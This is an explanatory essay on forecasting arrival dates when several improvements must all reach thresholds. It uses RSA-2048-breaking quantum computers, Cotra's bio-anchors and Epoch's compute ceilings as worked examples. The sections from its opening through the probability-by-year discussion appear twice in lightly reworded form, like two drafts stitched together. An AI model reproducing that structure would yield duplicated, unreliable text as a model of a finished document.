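# Forecasting an arrival date when several improvements must all reach a threshold

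## What this kind of forecast does

Some technologies arrive only when several improvements have each reached a required threshold. Forecasting the arrival date of such a technology means estimating when each improvement will reach its threshold and taking the latest of those dates.

A well-documented example is the question of when a quantum computer will break RSA-2048, a widely used form of public-key encryption. Each RSA-2048 public key contains a 2,048-bit number that is the product of two primes only the key's owner should know (*Building Shor's Algorithm in Lean*, 2026). Anyone who finds the primes has broken the key. This is beyond ordinary computers, since the best classical attack takes about 2<sup>112</sup> operations, according to Żarski, Miszczak and colleagues in *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* (2026). A quantum computer running Shor's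 algorithm, a factoring method from 1994, would need only billions. A machine big and reliable enough to do this is called a cryptographically relevant quantum computer, or CRQC, and nobody has built one.

The date depends on a machine's error rate and speed as well as its number of qubits (the quantum counterpart of bits). The obvious forecasting method, which plots the number of qubits in each year's best machine and extends the line to the number the attack needs, accounts only for the qubits. *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours* (Gidney and Ekerå, 2019) estimates that the attack needs 20 million qubits, assuming an error rate of one in a thousand operations, an error-correction cycle of one microsecond, and a control system that reacts within ten microseconds. A machine with 20 million qubits and an error rate of one in fifty could not carry out the attack. If its cycle were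 a thousand times slower, the eight-hour job would take most of a year.

The number of qubits required also changes. *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits* (Gidney, 2025) lowered it to 897,864, with a run of under a week, without changing the assumed hardware. Other designs need even fewer qubits because they assume different hardware. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes one, called Pinnacle, that would need fewer than 100,000 qubits, but each qubit would need links to ten others and the run would last nearly a month. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (October 2026) estimates 22,593 qubits and 3.14 days for a type of qubit that suppresses one kind of error in hardware. The number of qubits needed therefore can't be determined without specifying the type of machine, its error rate and its speed.

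A single trend line works when one improvement lags so far behind the others that it alone determines the arrival date. This may be true of Shor's algorithm, for which growth in qubit numbers is the main constraint in the forecasting model behind *Introducing the Quantum Economic Advantage Online Calculator* (2025). But a forecaster can't know that qubit count will be the last to reach its threshold without also estimating when the other improvements will reach theirs.

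### Qubits, errors and error correction

A physical qubit is one unit of hardware, such as a superconducting circuit or a trapped atom. Computations act on qubits through elementary operations called gates, and the gate error rate is the probability that a gate produces the wrong output. In *Forecasting timelines of quantum computing*, Sevilla and Riedel (2020) track the error rate of two-qubit gates because these fail much more often than single-qubit gates.

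The best quantum hardware makes far too many errors to break RSA-2048 on its own. Mothukuri and Parizi (2026), in *Securing Cryptography in the Age of Quantum Computing and AI*, report two-qubit gates in trapped ions that succeed more than 99.99% of the time. *Building Shor's Algorithm in Lean* uses a baseline of about 2.7 billion Toffoli gates (three-qubit operations) for one run against RSA-2048. Even if only one in 10,000 failed, the run would have at least 270,000 errors, and a few are enough to spoil the result.

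Error correction closes the gap by spreading the information of one logical qubit, the reliable unit that the algorithm works with, over many physical qubits and repeatedly measuring them for signs of errors. A decoder, an ordinary classical program or chip, uses those measurements to work out which errors have occurred. A new round of measurements arrives about every microsecond, so a decoder that can't keep up builds up a backlog and delays the whole computation.

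All this helps only if physical errors are rarer than a certain threshold, about one in a hundred for the surface code, the leading scheme for superconducting machines. Below the threshold, the logical error rate falls quickly with the code distance *d*, a measure of how much protection the code gives:

p<sub>L</sub> ≈ c × (p / p<sub>th</sub>)<sup>(d+1)/2</sup>

Here p<sub>L</sub> is the logical error rate, p the physical error rate, p<sub>th</sub> the threshold and c a constant. Each logical qubit takes up roughly 2d² physical qubits. If the gates are ten times better than the threshold, going from d = 25 to d = 27 takes about 208 more physical qubits per logical qubit and makes logical errors ten times rarer. If the gates are only twice as good as the threshold, the same 208 qubits halve the logical error rate. Better gates therefore reduce the number of qubits needed, which is one reason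 it's hard to treat gate quality and qubit count as unrelated.

On Google's Willow chip, announced in December 2024 with 105 physical qubits, errors fell as the error-correcting code grew. Mothukuri and Parizi count this as the main evidence that the approach can scale, and they put the current ratio at 250 to 1,000 physical qubits per logical qubit. *Resource Estimation via Efficient Compilation of Key Quantum Primitives* (2026) multiplies 729 physical qubits per logical qubit by 4,096 logical qubits to get a rough total of 3 million, but notes that this calculation ignores running time. The number of logical qubits required has also dropped, from about 6,190 for the 2019 design to 1,399 for the 2025 one, according to Żarski and colleagues.

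By contrast, *Quantum Horizon* (2026) reports that current machines have 1,000 to 1,200 physical qubits, and that demonstrations have reached somewhere between tens and roughly a hundred logical qubits. Other writers start their forecasts from about one logical qubit. They are presumably counting different things, since a logical qubit that survives a short demonstration may not survive billions of operations. The choice of starting count changes the forecast a good deal.

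### From growth rates to a date

Forecasts of this kind assume that each quantity improves exponentially, meaning by the same factor every year. People dispute this assumption, and even Sevilla and Riedel, who make it, call it optimistic, especially for gate errors.

The convenient unit for exponential growth is the e-fold, a multiplication by e, or about 2.72. If something improves at a rate of r e-folds per year, then after t years it has improved by a factor of e<sup>rt</sup>. The natural logarithm of 2 is 0.693, so

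years to double = 0.693 / r

At r = 0.4 a quantity grows by about half each year and doubles every 1.7 years. At r = 1.1 it triples each year and doubles in under eight months. For a quantity that should shrink, such as an error rate, the improvement is the old value divided by the new one.

Grover, Haile and colleagues (2026), in *A Scenario-Based Evaluation of CRQC+AI Vulnerability Spectrum for TLS 1.3 Cryptographic Dependencies*, turn this into a forecast with two formulas. They call each improvement a channel. For each one they take the required factor F, which is the multiple by which the channel must still improve, and the rate r. They add an acceleration factor A, which multiplies the rate; its purpose in their paper is to represent help from AI, and A = 1 means no help. The time that the channel needs, τ, is however long it takes for e<sup>A × r × τ</sup> to reach F:

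**τ = ln(F) / (A × r)**

The target date T then follows from the slowest channel:

**T = start date + largest τ**

Taking the largest time rather than the sum makes sense only if people work on all the channels at once. If engineers had to finish better gates before they could begin on faster decoders, the wait would be the sum of those two times.

The logarithm in the first formula has consequences that are easy to miss:

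| Required factor F | ln(F), in e-folds | Years at r = 0.4 | Years at r = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.69 | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| 10 | 2.30 | 5.8 | 2.3 |
| 100 | 4.61 | 11.5 | 4.6 |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 17.3 | 6.9 |

A tenfold improvement at the slower rate takes longer than a hundredfold improvement at the faster one. Getting F wrong by a factor of two shifts the forecast by one doubling time, but assuming twice the true rate halves the predicted wait. Most of the effort in a forecast like this should therefore probably go into estimating the rates.

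Take an invented machine with two channels and a start date of January 2026. It needs 100 times more qubits, and qubit numbers grow at 0.8 e-folds per year. It also needs an error rate eight times lower, and error rates improve at 0.3 e-folds per year. Without acceleration:

- qubits: τ = ln(100) / 0.8 = 4.61 / 0.8 = 5.8 years
- errors: τ = ln(8) / 0.3 = 2.08 / 0.3 = 6.9 years

The machine arrives 6.9 years after the start, in late 2032. The error rate is the binding channel, even though it has by far the smaller distance to cover. The qubits are ready about 1.2 years earlier, and this spare time is the qubit channel's slack. A forecast based only on the qubit trend, which is the more dramatic of the two, would have put the machine's arrival in 2031. Averaging the two times would also give a date that is too early, because the machine can't factor anything until both thresholds are met.

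Grover and colleagues do the same calculation for breaking RSA-2048, with four channels. They find that the number of logical qubits is the last to reach its threshold, in about 2032 if progress doesn't accelerate.

### Reading a probability by year

Nobody knows the rates exactly, so a single date is too precise. Suppose that in the invented case the error rate might improve at 0.25, 0.3 or 0.4 e-folds per year, each equally likely, while the qubit figures are certain. Arrival would then come in 2034, late 2032 or 2031, respectively. At the fastest rate, errors would be low enough after 5.2 years, but the qubits would still take 5.8, so they would determine the arrival date.

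These three dates, with a probability of one third each, form a probability distribution over T. A realistic forecast has many uncertain inputs, and a computer draws values for all of them thousands of times, but the result is still a probability distribution over T. Forecasters usually report it as P(T ≤ year), the probability that the machine has arrived by the end of that year. In the invented case, P(T ≤ 2031) is one third, P(T ≤ 2032) and P(T ≤ 2033) are both two thirds, and P(T ≤ 2034) is 1. This probability never falls from one year to the next. The probability that the machine arrives between the end of one year and the end of a later year is the later figure minus the earlier one.

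This makes it possible to compare forecasts that look quite different. *Assessing the Benefits and Risks of Quantum Computers* (2024) cites two for RSA-2048. Sevilla and Riedel's extrapolation gives less than 5% before 2039, and a 2022 survey of experts gives 50% by 2037. If both are meant as overall odds, they are incompatible, because the cumulative probability can't fall between 2037 and 2039. However, I would not read Sevilla and Riedel's figure as overall odds.

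## What this kind of forecast does

Some technologies arrive only when several improvements have each reached a required threshold. Forecasting the arrival date requires estimating how long each improvement will take and using the longest estimate.

A well-documented example is forecasting when a quantum computer will break RSA-2048, a widely used form of public-key encryption. Each RSA-2048 public key contains a 2,048-bit number that is the product of two secret primes, and anyone who finds the primes has broken the key (*Building Shor's Algorithm in Lean*, 2026). This is impractical for ordinary computers. *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* (Żarski, Miszczak and colleagues, 2026) puts the best classical attack at about 2<sup>112</sup> operations. A quantum computer running Shor's algorithm, a factoring method from 1994, would need only billions.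 A machine big and reliable enough to do this is called a cryptographically relevant quantum computer (CRQC), and nobody has built one.

The date depends on machines' error rates and speed as well as their number of qubits (the quantum counterpart of bits). A forecast that plots only the qubit count of each year's best machine, and extends the line to the number the attack needs, leaves out error rate and speed. *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours* (Gidney and Ekerå, 2019) estimates that number at 20 million, assuming an error rate of one in a thousand operations, an error-correction cycle of one microsecond, and a control system that reacts within ten microseconds. A machine with 20 million qubits but an error rate of one in fifty could not run the attack. With the assumed error rate but a cycle a thousand times slower, the attack would take most of a year instead of eight hours.

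The threshold also changes. Gidney (2025), in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits*, reduced the requirement to 897,864 qubits and a run of under a week without changing the assumed error rate or cycle time. Other designs need fewer qubits because they assume different hardware. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes one, called Pinnacle, that would need fewer than 100,000 qubits, but each qubit would need links to ten others and the run would last nearly a month. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (October 2026) estimated 22,593 qubits and 3.14 days for a type of qubit that suppresses one kind of error in hardware. So a qubit threshold applies only to a particular type of machine, error rate and speed.

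A single trend line is enough when one improvement will reach its threshold so much later than the others that it alone sets the arrival date. This may be true of Shor's algorithm, since growth in qubit numbers is its main constraint in the forecasting model behind *Introducing the Quantum Economic Advantage Online Calculator* (2025). But a forecaster can't know that qubit count will be last without also estimating when the other improvements will reach their thresholds.

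### Qubits, errors and error correction

A physical qubit is one unit of hardware, such as a superconducting circuit or a trapped atom. Gates are the elementary operations that computations perform on qubits, and the gate error rate is the probability that a gate produces the wrong output. In *Forecasting timelines of quantum computing*, Sevilla and Riedel (2020) track the error rate of two-qubit gates because these typically fail much more often than single-qubit gates.

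The best quantum hardware is not nearly accurate enough on its own to break RSA-2048. *Securing Cryptography in the Age of Quantum Computing and AI* (Mothukuri and Parizi, 2026) reports two-qubit trapped-ion gates that succeed more than 99.99% of the time. *Building Shor's Algorithm in Lean* uses a baseline of about 2.7 billion Toffoli gates (three-qubit operations) for one run against RSA-2048. Even if only one in 10,000 of those gates failed, the run would contain about 270,000 errors.

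Error correction closes the gap by spreading the information of one logical qubit, the reliable unit that the algorithm works with, over many physical qubits and repeatedly measuring them for signs of errors. A decoder, a classical program or chip, works out from those measurements which errors have occurred. A new round of measurements arrives about every microsecond, so a decoder that can't keep up builds a backlog and delays the whole computation.

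All this helps only if physical errors are rarer than a certain threshold, about one in a hundred for the surface code, the leading scheme for superconducting machines. Below the threshold, the logical error rate falls quickly with the code distance *d*, a measure of how much protection the code gives:

p<sub>L</sub> ≈ c × (p / p<sub>th</sub>)<sup>(d+1)/2</sup>

In this formula p<sub>L</sub> is the logical error rate, p the physical one, p<sub>th</sub> the threshold and c a constant. Each logical qubit takes up roughly 2d² physical qubits, so going from d = 25 to d = 27 adds about 208 physical qubits per logical qubit. This makes logical errors ten times rarer if the gates are ten times better than the threshold, but only halves the error rate if they are twice as good as the threshold. Better gates therefore reduce the number of qubits needed, which is one reason it's hard to treat gate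 quality and qubit count as unrelated.

Google's Willow chip, announced in December 2024 with 105 physical qubits, showed errors falling as the error-correcting code grew, and Mothukuri and Parizi read this as evidence that the approach can scale. They estimate that each logical qubit currently requires 250 to 1,000 physical qubits. *Resource Estimation via Efficient Compilation of Key Quantum Primitives* (2026) roughly estimates a total of 3 million physical qubits by multiplying 729 physical qubits by 4,096 logical ones, but cautions that this simple calculation ignores running time. The number of logical qubits has also fallen, from about 6,190 for the 2019 design to 1,399 for the 2025 one, according to Żarski and colleagues.

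By comparison, *Quantum Horizon* (2026) reports that current machines have 1,000 to 1,200 physical qubits and that demonstrations have reached tens to roughly a hundred logical qubits.

### From growth rates to a date

Forecasts of this kind assume that each improvement is exponential, meaning that the quantity improves by the same factor every year. People dispute this assumption. Sevilla and Riedel make it themselves but call it optimistic, especially for gate errors.

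The convenient unit for exponential growth is the e-fold, a multiplication by e, or about 2.72. If something improves at a rate of r e-folds per year, then after t years it has improved by a factor of e<sup>rt</sup>. The natural logarithm of 2 is 0.693, so

years to double = 0.693 / r

At r = 0.4, a quantity grows by about half each year and doubles every 1.7 years. At r = 1.1, it triples each year and doubles in under eight months. For a quantity that should shrink, such as an error rate, the improvement is the old value divided by the new one.

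Grover, Haile and colleagues (2026), in *A Scenario-Based Evaluation of CRQC+AI Vulnerability Spectrum for TLS 1.3 Cryptographic Dependencies*, turn this into a forecast with two formulas. They call each improvement a channel. For each one they take the required factor F, which is the multiple by which the channel must still improve, and the rate r. They add an acceleration factor A, which multiplies the rate; in their paper it represents help from AI, and A = 1 means no help. The time that the channel needs, τ, is however long it takes for e<sup>A × r × τ</sup> to reach F:

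**τ = ln(F) / (A × r)**

The target date T then follows from the slowest channel:

**T = start date + largest τ**

Taking the largest time instead of the sum only makes sense if people work on all the channels at once. If engineers had to finish better gates before starting on faster decoders, the forecast would have to add those two times.

The logarithm in the first formula has consequences that are easy to miss:

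| Required factor F | ln(F), in e-folds | Years at r = 0.4 | Years at r = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.69 | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| 10 | 2.30 | 5.8 | 2.3 |
| 100 | 4.61 | 11.5 | 4.6 |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 17.3 | 6.9 |

Forecasters should probably put most of their effort into estimating the rates. A tenfold improvement at the slower rate takes longer than a hundredfold improvement at the faster one. Getting F wrong by a factor of two shifts the forecast by only one doubling time, but assuming twice the true rate halves the entire predicted wait.

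Take an invented machine with two channels and a start date of January 2026. It needs 100 times more qubits, and qubit numbers grow at 0.8 e-folds per year. It also needs an error rate eight times lower, and error rates improve at 0.3 e-folds per year. Without acceleration:

- qubits: τ = ln(100) / 0.8 = 4.61 / 0.8 = 5.8 years
- errors: τ = ln(8) / 0.3 = 2.08 / 0.3 = 6.9 years

The machine arrives 6.9 years after the start, in late 2032. The error rate is the binding channel, even though it has by far the smaller distance to cover. The qubits are ready about 1.2 years before the error rate is, and this spare time is the qubit channel's slack. A forecast based only on the qubit trend, the more dramatic of the two, would have put the machine's arrival in 2031. Averaging the two times also gives too early a date, because the machine needs both improvements to work.

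Grover and colleagues do the same calculation for breaking RSA-2048, using four channels. They find that the number of logical qubits is the last to reach its threshold, in about 2032 if progress doesn't accelerate.

### Reading a probability by year

The rates aren't known exactly, so a single date would be too precise. Suppose that in the invented case the error rate could improve at 0.25, 0.3 or 0.4 e-folds per year, each equally likely, while the qubit figures are certain. The machine would then arrive in 2034, late 2032 or 2031, respectively. At the fastest rate, errors would reach their threshold after 5.2 years, but the qubits would take 5.8 years to reach theirs, so the qubits would determine the arrival date.

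Those dates, with a probability of one third each, are a probability distribution over T. A realistic forecast has many uncertain inputs, and a computer draws values for all of them thousands of times, but the result is still a distribution over T. Forecasters usually report it as P(T ≤ year), the probability that the machine has arrived by the end of that year. In the invented case, P(T ≤ 2031) is one third, P(T ≤ 2032) is two thirds, P(T ≤ 2033) is still two thirds, and P(T ≤ 2034) is 1. This probability never falls from one year to the next. The chance that the machine arrives after the end of one year and by the end of a later one is the later year's probability minus the earlier year's.

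This form suits people who have a deadline. A US executive order of June 2026 gives federal agencies until the end of 2030 to move their most important systems to quantum-resistant key exchange. For these agencies, P(T ≤ 2030) is the chance that the deadline is too late.

It also makes forecasts comparable. *Assessing the Benefits and Risks of Quantum Computers* (2024) cites two forecasts of when a quantum computer will be able to break RSA-2048. Sevilla and Riedel's extrapolation gives less than 5% before 2039, and a 2022 survey of experts gives 50% by 2037. The probability that one has arrived can't fall between 2037 and 2039, so the two forecasts can't both be right as overall odds. Sevilla and Riedel warn against reading theirs as overall odds. Their 5% describes what past trends allow, given their model, and they expect that a considered judgement using other evidence would be quite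 different. Their threshold is also 4,100 logical qubits, about three times what Gidney's 2025 design needs.

Grover and colleagues say their two formulas should lead to P(T ≤ year), but the probabilities they publish come from a separate model in an appendix. When the inputs are ranges, a date calculated from the longest path alone tends to be too early, which schedulers call merge bias.

### Where the method comes from

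Project planners have used the logic of the second formula since the late 1950s, when DuPont introduced the critical path method and the US Navy's Polaris missile programme introduced PERT. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, still gives the rule in its scheduling guidance, which says that where parallel paths merge, the latest one determines the timing. A construction planner knows from earlier projects roughly how long plumbing tests take, but nobody has built a CRQC, so Grover and colleagues calculate the durations from growth rates.

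Their paper is a preprint, dated 23 July 2026 and revised on 7 September. All five authors have ties to EnQuanta, a company that sells quantum-resistant encryption products. The conflict-of-interest statement lists two as employees and two as consultants, and the fifth gives the company as his affiliation. They disclose that this gives them a financial interest in the kind of encryption they recommend, and an early date for a CRQC is good for that business. They describe the result as a scenario stress test, not a forecast.

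The conflict of interest doesn't affect the formulas, since anyone can check the algebra. It could affect the inputs, but they don't all favor an earlier date. Grover and colleagues start from about one logical qubit today, while *Quantum Horizon* counts up to roughly a hundred. Presumably the two count different things, since a logical qubit that survives a short demonstration may not survive billions of operations. But the lower count makes the forecast later. Starting from a hundred, with the same growth rate, there would be enough logical qubits about four years sooner. The forecast date would move only about two years, from roughly 2032 to roughly 2030, because decoder speed would then be the slowest channel. The acceleration factors deserve more suspicion. Their ranges all begin at 1, so AI can speed up a channel or leave it unchanged, but no setting allows for progress slower than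 the baseline.

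## Deciding which improvements count as separate channels

### Choosing a target that someone could check

The list of channels depends on the target, so a forecaster has to define the target first, precisely enough that an observer could tell whether anyone had met it. "Breaking RSA-2048" is too vague, since published designs take anywhere from eight hours to nearly a month. Breaking keys that expire within a day requires a faster machine than decrypting archived secrets that will still matter in ten years.

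The arrival date also depends on whether the achievement must be public. Grover and colleagues sketch a scenario in which a quantum computer breaks RSA-2048 around 2032 and the world finds out almost at once, but they concede that a government would be unlikely to announce such a success. A checkable target might be that someone has publicly factored a 2,048-bit RSA number chosen by an outside party, using no more than a week of machine time. That could happen well after the first secret success.

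The forecaster also has to decide whether to predict what will be possible or what people will do. *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, a 2024 study by the research institute Epoch AI, estimates that training runs (the computation that produces an AI model) of up to about 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP, or basic arithmetic operations, will be technically feasible by 2030. That is 10,000 times its estimate for GPT-4. The hardware would cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and Epoch leaves open whether any company would pay. Epoch's forecast therefore doesn't include willingness to invest as a channel, but a forecast of when somebody will train such a model would have to.

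### The test for a channel

An improvement counts as a separate channel if the target can't be reached without it, no matter how far the other improvements go. When applied to the four channels that Grover and colleagues use for RSA-2048, this test gives less clear results than one might expect.

The number of logical qubits counts as a separate channel. Grover and colleagues estimate that the algorithm needs about 1,400 logical qubits, and a machine with 50 couldn't run it even with perfect gates.

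The gate error rate counts as a separate channel until it falls below the error-correction threshold, because nothing can substitute for better gates before then. After that, a builder can make up for mediocre gates with more physical qubits, so further improvement in the error rate just makes the machine smaller.

Code efficiency, meaning how few physical qubits it takes to make a logical one, seems not to count as a separate channel. If codes never improved, a builder could still reach 1,400 logical qubits by making more physical ones. Grover and colleagues give code efficiency its own channel, with a required factor of 3 and a rate of 0.4 e-folds per year, so it takes 2.7 years. But better codes are one way the number of logical qubits grows, so the model counts them twice. This doesn't change the forecast date, because the logical qubits take 6.3 years. If code efficiency had come last,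 it would have made the forecast too late.

Whether the decoder's delay counts as a separate channel depends on the target run time. Grover and colleagues want the delay to fall from about 60 microseconds to about one. A decoder that can't keep up would ruin the computation, but one that keeps up and delivers each answer 60 microseconds late would only slow it down. Gidney and Ekerå's design allows ten microseconds for the control system to react, so the slower decoder might make a run about six times as long. That rules out a one-week target for Gidney's 2025 design. With a two-month limit, the delay might not need to improve.

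### Largest time, added rates or added times

Suppose a technology has to become 1,000 times better, and three improvements contribute at 0.3, 0.5 and 0.4 e-folds per year. How long this takes depends on how they combine:

| What the target requires | Calculation | Years |
|---|---|---|
| A total factor of 1,000, from any mix | 6.91 / (0.3 + 0.5 + 0.4) | 5.8 |
| A factor of 10 from each, all worked on at once | largest of 7.7, 4.6 and 5.8 | 7.7 |
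| A factor of 10 from each, one after another | 7.7 + 4.6 + 5.8 | 18.0 |

When improvements multiply into one total, their rates add, because e<sup>0.3t</sup> × e<sup>0.5t</sup> × e<sup>0.4t</sup> = e<sup>1.2t</sup>. The total reaches 1,000 after about 5.8 years, when the slowest improvement has supplied a factor of only 5.6 but the fastest has made up for it by supplying 17.8. If each improvement must supply its own factor of 10, the surplus from the fastest doesn't help, and the arrival date depends on the slowest.

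The gap between these two answers always runs in the same direction. Since ln(F) for each improvement equals r × τ, adding the rates gives

**years = (r₁τ₁ + r₂τ₂ + r₃τ₃) / (r₁ + r₂ + r₃)**

Adding the rates gives an average of the separate times, weighted by rate, and an average can't exceed the largest time. If the improvements are all necessary, the forecast date will therefore be too early unless they all finish together. Taking the largest time gives too late a date when the improvements could have made up for each other.

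Adding the times is right for steps that can't overlap. Epoch estimates that a developer who decided to build new power stations for AI training would wait three to five years for the electricity. The training run would then take two to nine months. If the run depends on the new stations, it would end roughly three to six years after the decision, and faster chips wouldn't shorten the construction.

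### Cotra's model of affordable computation

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 biological-anchors model is probably the best-known AI forecast built on added rates. It estimates when a developer could afford to train a transformative model, meaning one with an impact at least as profound as the Industrial Revolution's. According to Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*, Cotra first estimated how much computation the training would take with 2020 algorithms, mostly by comparison with biology. She got about 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP from the computation a human brain performs as a person grows up, and about 10<sup>41</sup> from all the neural computation in evolutionary history. She gave most weight to estimates in between, which combined the brain's processing power with data on how neural networks learn.

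She then projected three trends. The price of computation would halve about every 2.5 years, the efficiency of algorithms would double every two to three years, and spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025. None of these counts as a separate channel, because if computing prices stopped falling, bigger budgets and better algorithms would still bring the training run within reach, though later. The threshold applies to the product of all three, called effective compute.

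If algorithmic efficiency doubles every 2.5 years, the three rates are 0.28, 0.28 and 0.35 e-folds per year, which add up to 0.90, or growth of about 2.5 times a year. Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) puts GPT-3, the most advanced AI model of 2020, at about 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. Cotra's most heavily weighted anchor was centred on 3 × 10<sup>34</sup> FLOP, which is 26.4 e-folds higher. At 0.90 e-folds per year, closing that gap takes 29 years, giving an arrival date of 2049. Cotra's full model gave a median of 2052, which she rounded to 2050. It also included limits that this rough version leaves out, such as a cap on spending at 1% of the largest country's GDP and a levelling off in the price of computation after it had fallen by a factor of a million.

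Alexander reports that effective compute has grown by a factor of 10.7 a year, much faster than the 3.6 Cotra forecast. (That forecast is higher than the 2.5 above, perhaps because Cotra expected spending to rise especially fast before 2025.) At 10.7 times a year, the same 26.4 e-folds take only 11 years and end in 2031. Alexander cites a similar result from John Crox, who put updated inputs into a 2023 successor to Cotra's model and got 2030. Cotra had moved her own median to 2040 by 2022.

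Most of the error came from algorithms, which improved by a factor of about 3 a year instead of the forecast 1.3. Cotra had relied mainly on one study of image classifiers, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 system halved every 16 months. She then assumed slower progress than that, partly because researchers find it easier to optimise for a narrow benchmark than for a transformative task. She said she had spent less time on this input than on any other main part of the model. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three newer estimates for language models, with halving times of six to eight months.

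Because the rates add, this entire error carried into the total. The difference between a factor of 3 and a factor of 1.3 is 0.84 e-folds per year, nearly as much as the combined rate of 0.90 calculated above. If the three improvements had been separate requirements, underestimating the rate of one that finished early would not have changed the date.

Critics disagree about whether the growth rates were the only serious problem. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026) argues that estimating the computation required was the hard part and that Cotra got it badly wrong. Alexander replies, in effect, that this hardly matters, because the high and low anchors cancel out and the most plausible one lies near the average. That seems too generous, because Cotra's neural network anchors alone range from about 10<sup>32</sup> to 10<sup>37</sup> FLOP, depending on how long a task the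 model must learn to handle. Covering that range would take about 13 years at 0.90 e-folds per year, or about five at the faster rate Alexander reports.

### Epoch's four ceilings

Epoch's 2024 study uses the other main structure. It estimates how large a training run each of four constraints would allow by 2030:

| Constraint | Largest training run in 2030, in FLOP |
|---|---|
| Power, at a single campus | 10<sup>28</sup> to 3 × 10<sup>29</sup> |
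| Power, spread over several sites | 2 × 10<sup>28</sup> to 2 × 10<sup>30</sup> |
| Chips | 10<sup>29</sup> to 5 × 10<sup>30</sup> |
| Training data | 6 × 10<sup>28</sup> to 2 × 10<sup>32</sup> |
| Latency | 3 × 10<sup>30</sup> to 10<sup>32</sup> |

Latency limits the size of a training run because only so many steps fit into a few months. Each step takes a minimum time, since chips have to finish one calculation and exchange results before they can start the next. The lowest of the four limits determines how large a run can be. Epoch concluded that 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP was feasible, and that power would likely be the first limit reached, followed by chips.

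This is the largest-time rule in reverse. Grover and colleagues estimate when each channel will meet a fixed requirement, while Epoch estimates how far each constraint will let developers go by a fixed year. If all the ceilings rise over time, the minimum ceiling passes 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP on the day the last ceiling does.

Within each ceiling, though, improvements multiply. Training Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, used about 27 megawatts, and a run of 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP would need 5,000 times as much computation. Epoch expected chips to become four times more energy-efficient, lower-precision arithmetic to halve the energy needed again, and runs to last three times as long. Together these reduce the power needed by a factor of 24, so the run would need about 200 times as much power as Llama's, or roughly 6 gigawatts. Energy efficiency shouldn't count as a separate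 channel here, because a developer could make up for disappointing chips by using more electricity.

For its power estimate, Epoch compares the limit for a single campus with the limit for several connected sites and uses the higher one, because a developer needs only one of the two arrangements to work. Spreading a run over several sites gives a developer access to more electricity but requires fast connections between them, so the limit for that arrangement is the lower of the electricity and connection limits.

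Epoch's later work mostly supports the 2024 analysis. Its researchers estimated in April 2025 that the leading AI supercomputer of June 2030 would need 2 million chips, $200 billion and 9 gigawatts if trends continued. According to PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*, they thought companies could probably get the chips and the money but might run short of power. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* still forecasts exponential growth until 2030. The credible reasons it gives for a slowdown include shortages of chips or energy, but also regulation and a change in investor sentiment, neither of which was among the four ceilings.

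Chip supply has so far grown about as expected. The 2024 study assumed that production would grow by 30% to 100% a year and that new chips would get 44% faster each year, so the total computing power of new chips would grow 1.9 to 2.9 times a year. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024.

The share of available power that one training run can use is less certain. The 2024 study assumed that a leading company might devote 80% of its AI power to its largest run, which gave a central estimate of 8 gigawatts for a run spread over several sites. Epoch AI's *Power Demands of Frontier AI Training* finds that AI power demand is currently split about equally between training, experiments and serving users. If the largest run got a third of the company's AI power instead of 80%, the estimate would fall from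 8 gigawatts to a little over 3, about half of what the run would need. A company could pause other work for a few months to free up power, but this could be expensive, because *AI scaling* reports that demand for the output of AI models appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply it.

### Separate conditions with shared causes

Orbital data centres, which would run computers on solar power in space, show that improvements can be separate requirements without being independent. Turyshev (2026), in *Orbital Data Centers*, works out what it would take for them to compete with data centres on the ground for ordinary computing. He doesn't forecast a date, but his conditions have the structure that such a forecast would need:

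- (launch cost + build cost per kilogram) × kilograms per kilowatt + communications cost + operating cost must not exceed the cost of ground infrastructure per kilowatt.
- The data sent between orbit and the ground, per unit of computing energy, must not exceed what the links can sustain.

Computing hardware also has to stay in use long enough to justify its cost, since radiation, debris and obsolescence reduce how much computing it delivers. Meeting only one of these conditions isn't enough. For example, cheap launches wouldn't help customers on Earth if the links couldn't carry their data.

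Within the cost condition, a lower price per kilogram and a lighter design can partly substitute for each other because the formula multiplies price by mass, but cheaper launches are close to being a separate requirement. Turyshev's example has a mass of 40 kilograms per kilowatt and has to match ground infrastructure costing $10,000 to $40,000 per kilowatt, which leaves $250 to $1,000 per kilogram for launch and construction combined. Launch alone costs about $3,400 per kilogram on SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket, or 3.4 to 13.5 times that amount. At that price, the whole spacecraft would have to weigh less than 12 kilograms per kilowatt even if building it cost nothing. In Turyshev's base case, the solar panels, batteries and radiators alone come to 29.4 kilograms per kilowatt.

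Some design choices affect several conditions. Turyshev's reference design sends traffic to Earth through a small number of gateway satellites. The choice of gateways affects the system's mass and how much data it can send, and how operators schedule them affects how much of the time the processors can do useful work. Cost and communications are still separate conditions, because either can fail while the other holds, but a forecaster shouldn't treat their probabilities as independent.

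Which improvements count as channels also depends on the target. A satellite that processes its own sensor data and sends down only the results needs much less link capacity, so communications may not be a channel for that use.

### Splitting too finely and leaving something out

A long list of channels can distort a forecast, even though it can look more careful than a short one. Suppose four channels are independent and each has a 90% chance of being ready by 2035. The chance that all four are ready is 66%. If the forecaster splits each channel in two and gives every half the same 90% chance, the chance that all are ready falls to 43%, although nothing about the technology has changed. The extra pessimism is justified only if each half can fail on its own and the forecaster has evidence that its chance is 90%.

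Epoch's treatment of chips is a reasonable compromise. It uses one range of growth rates for both advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory, the two main production bottlenecks. It treats the supply of silicon wafers as a separate limit, which Epoch found made no significant difference by 2030.

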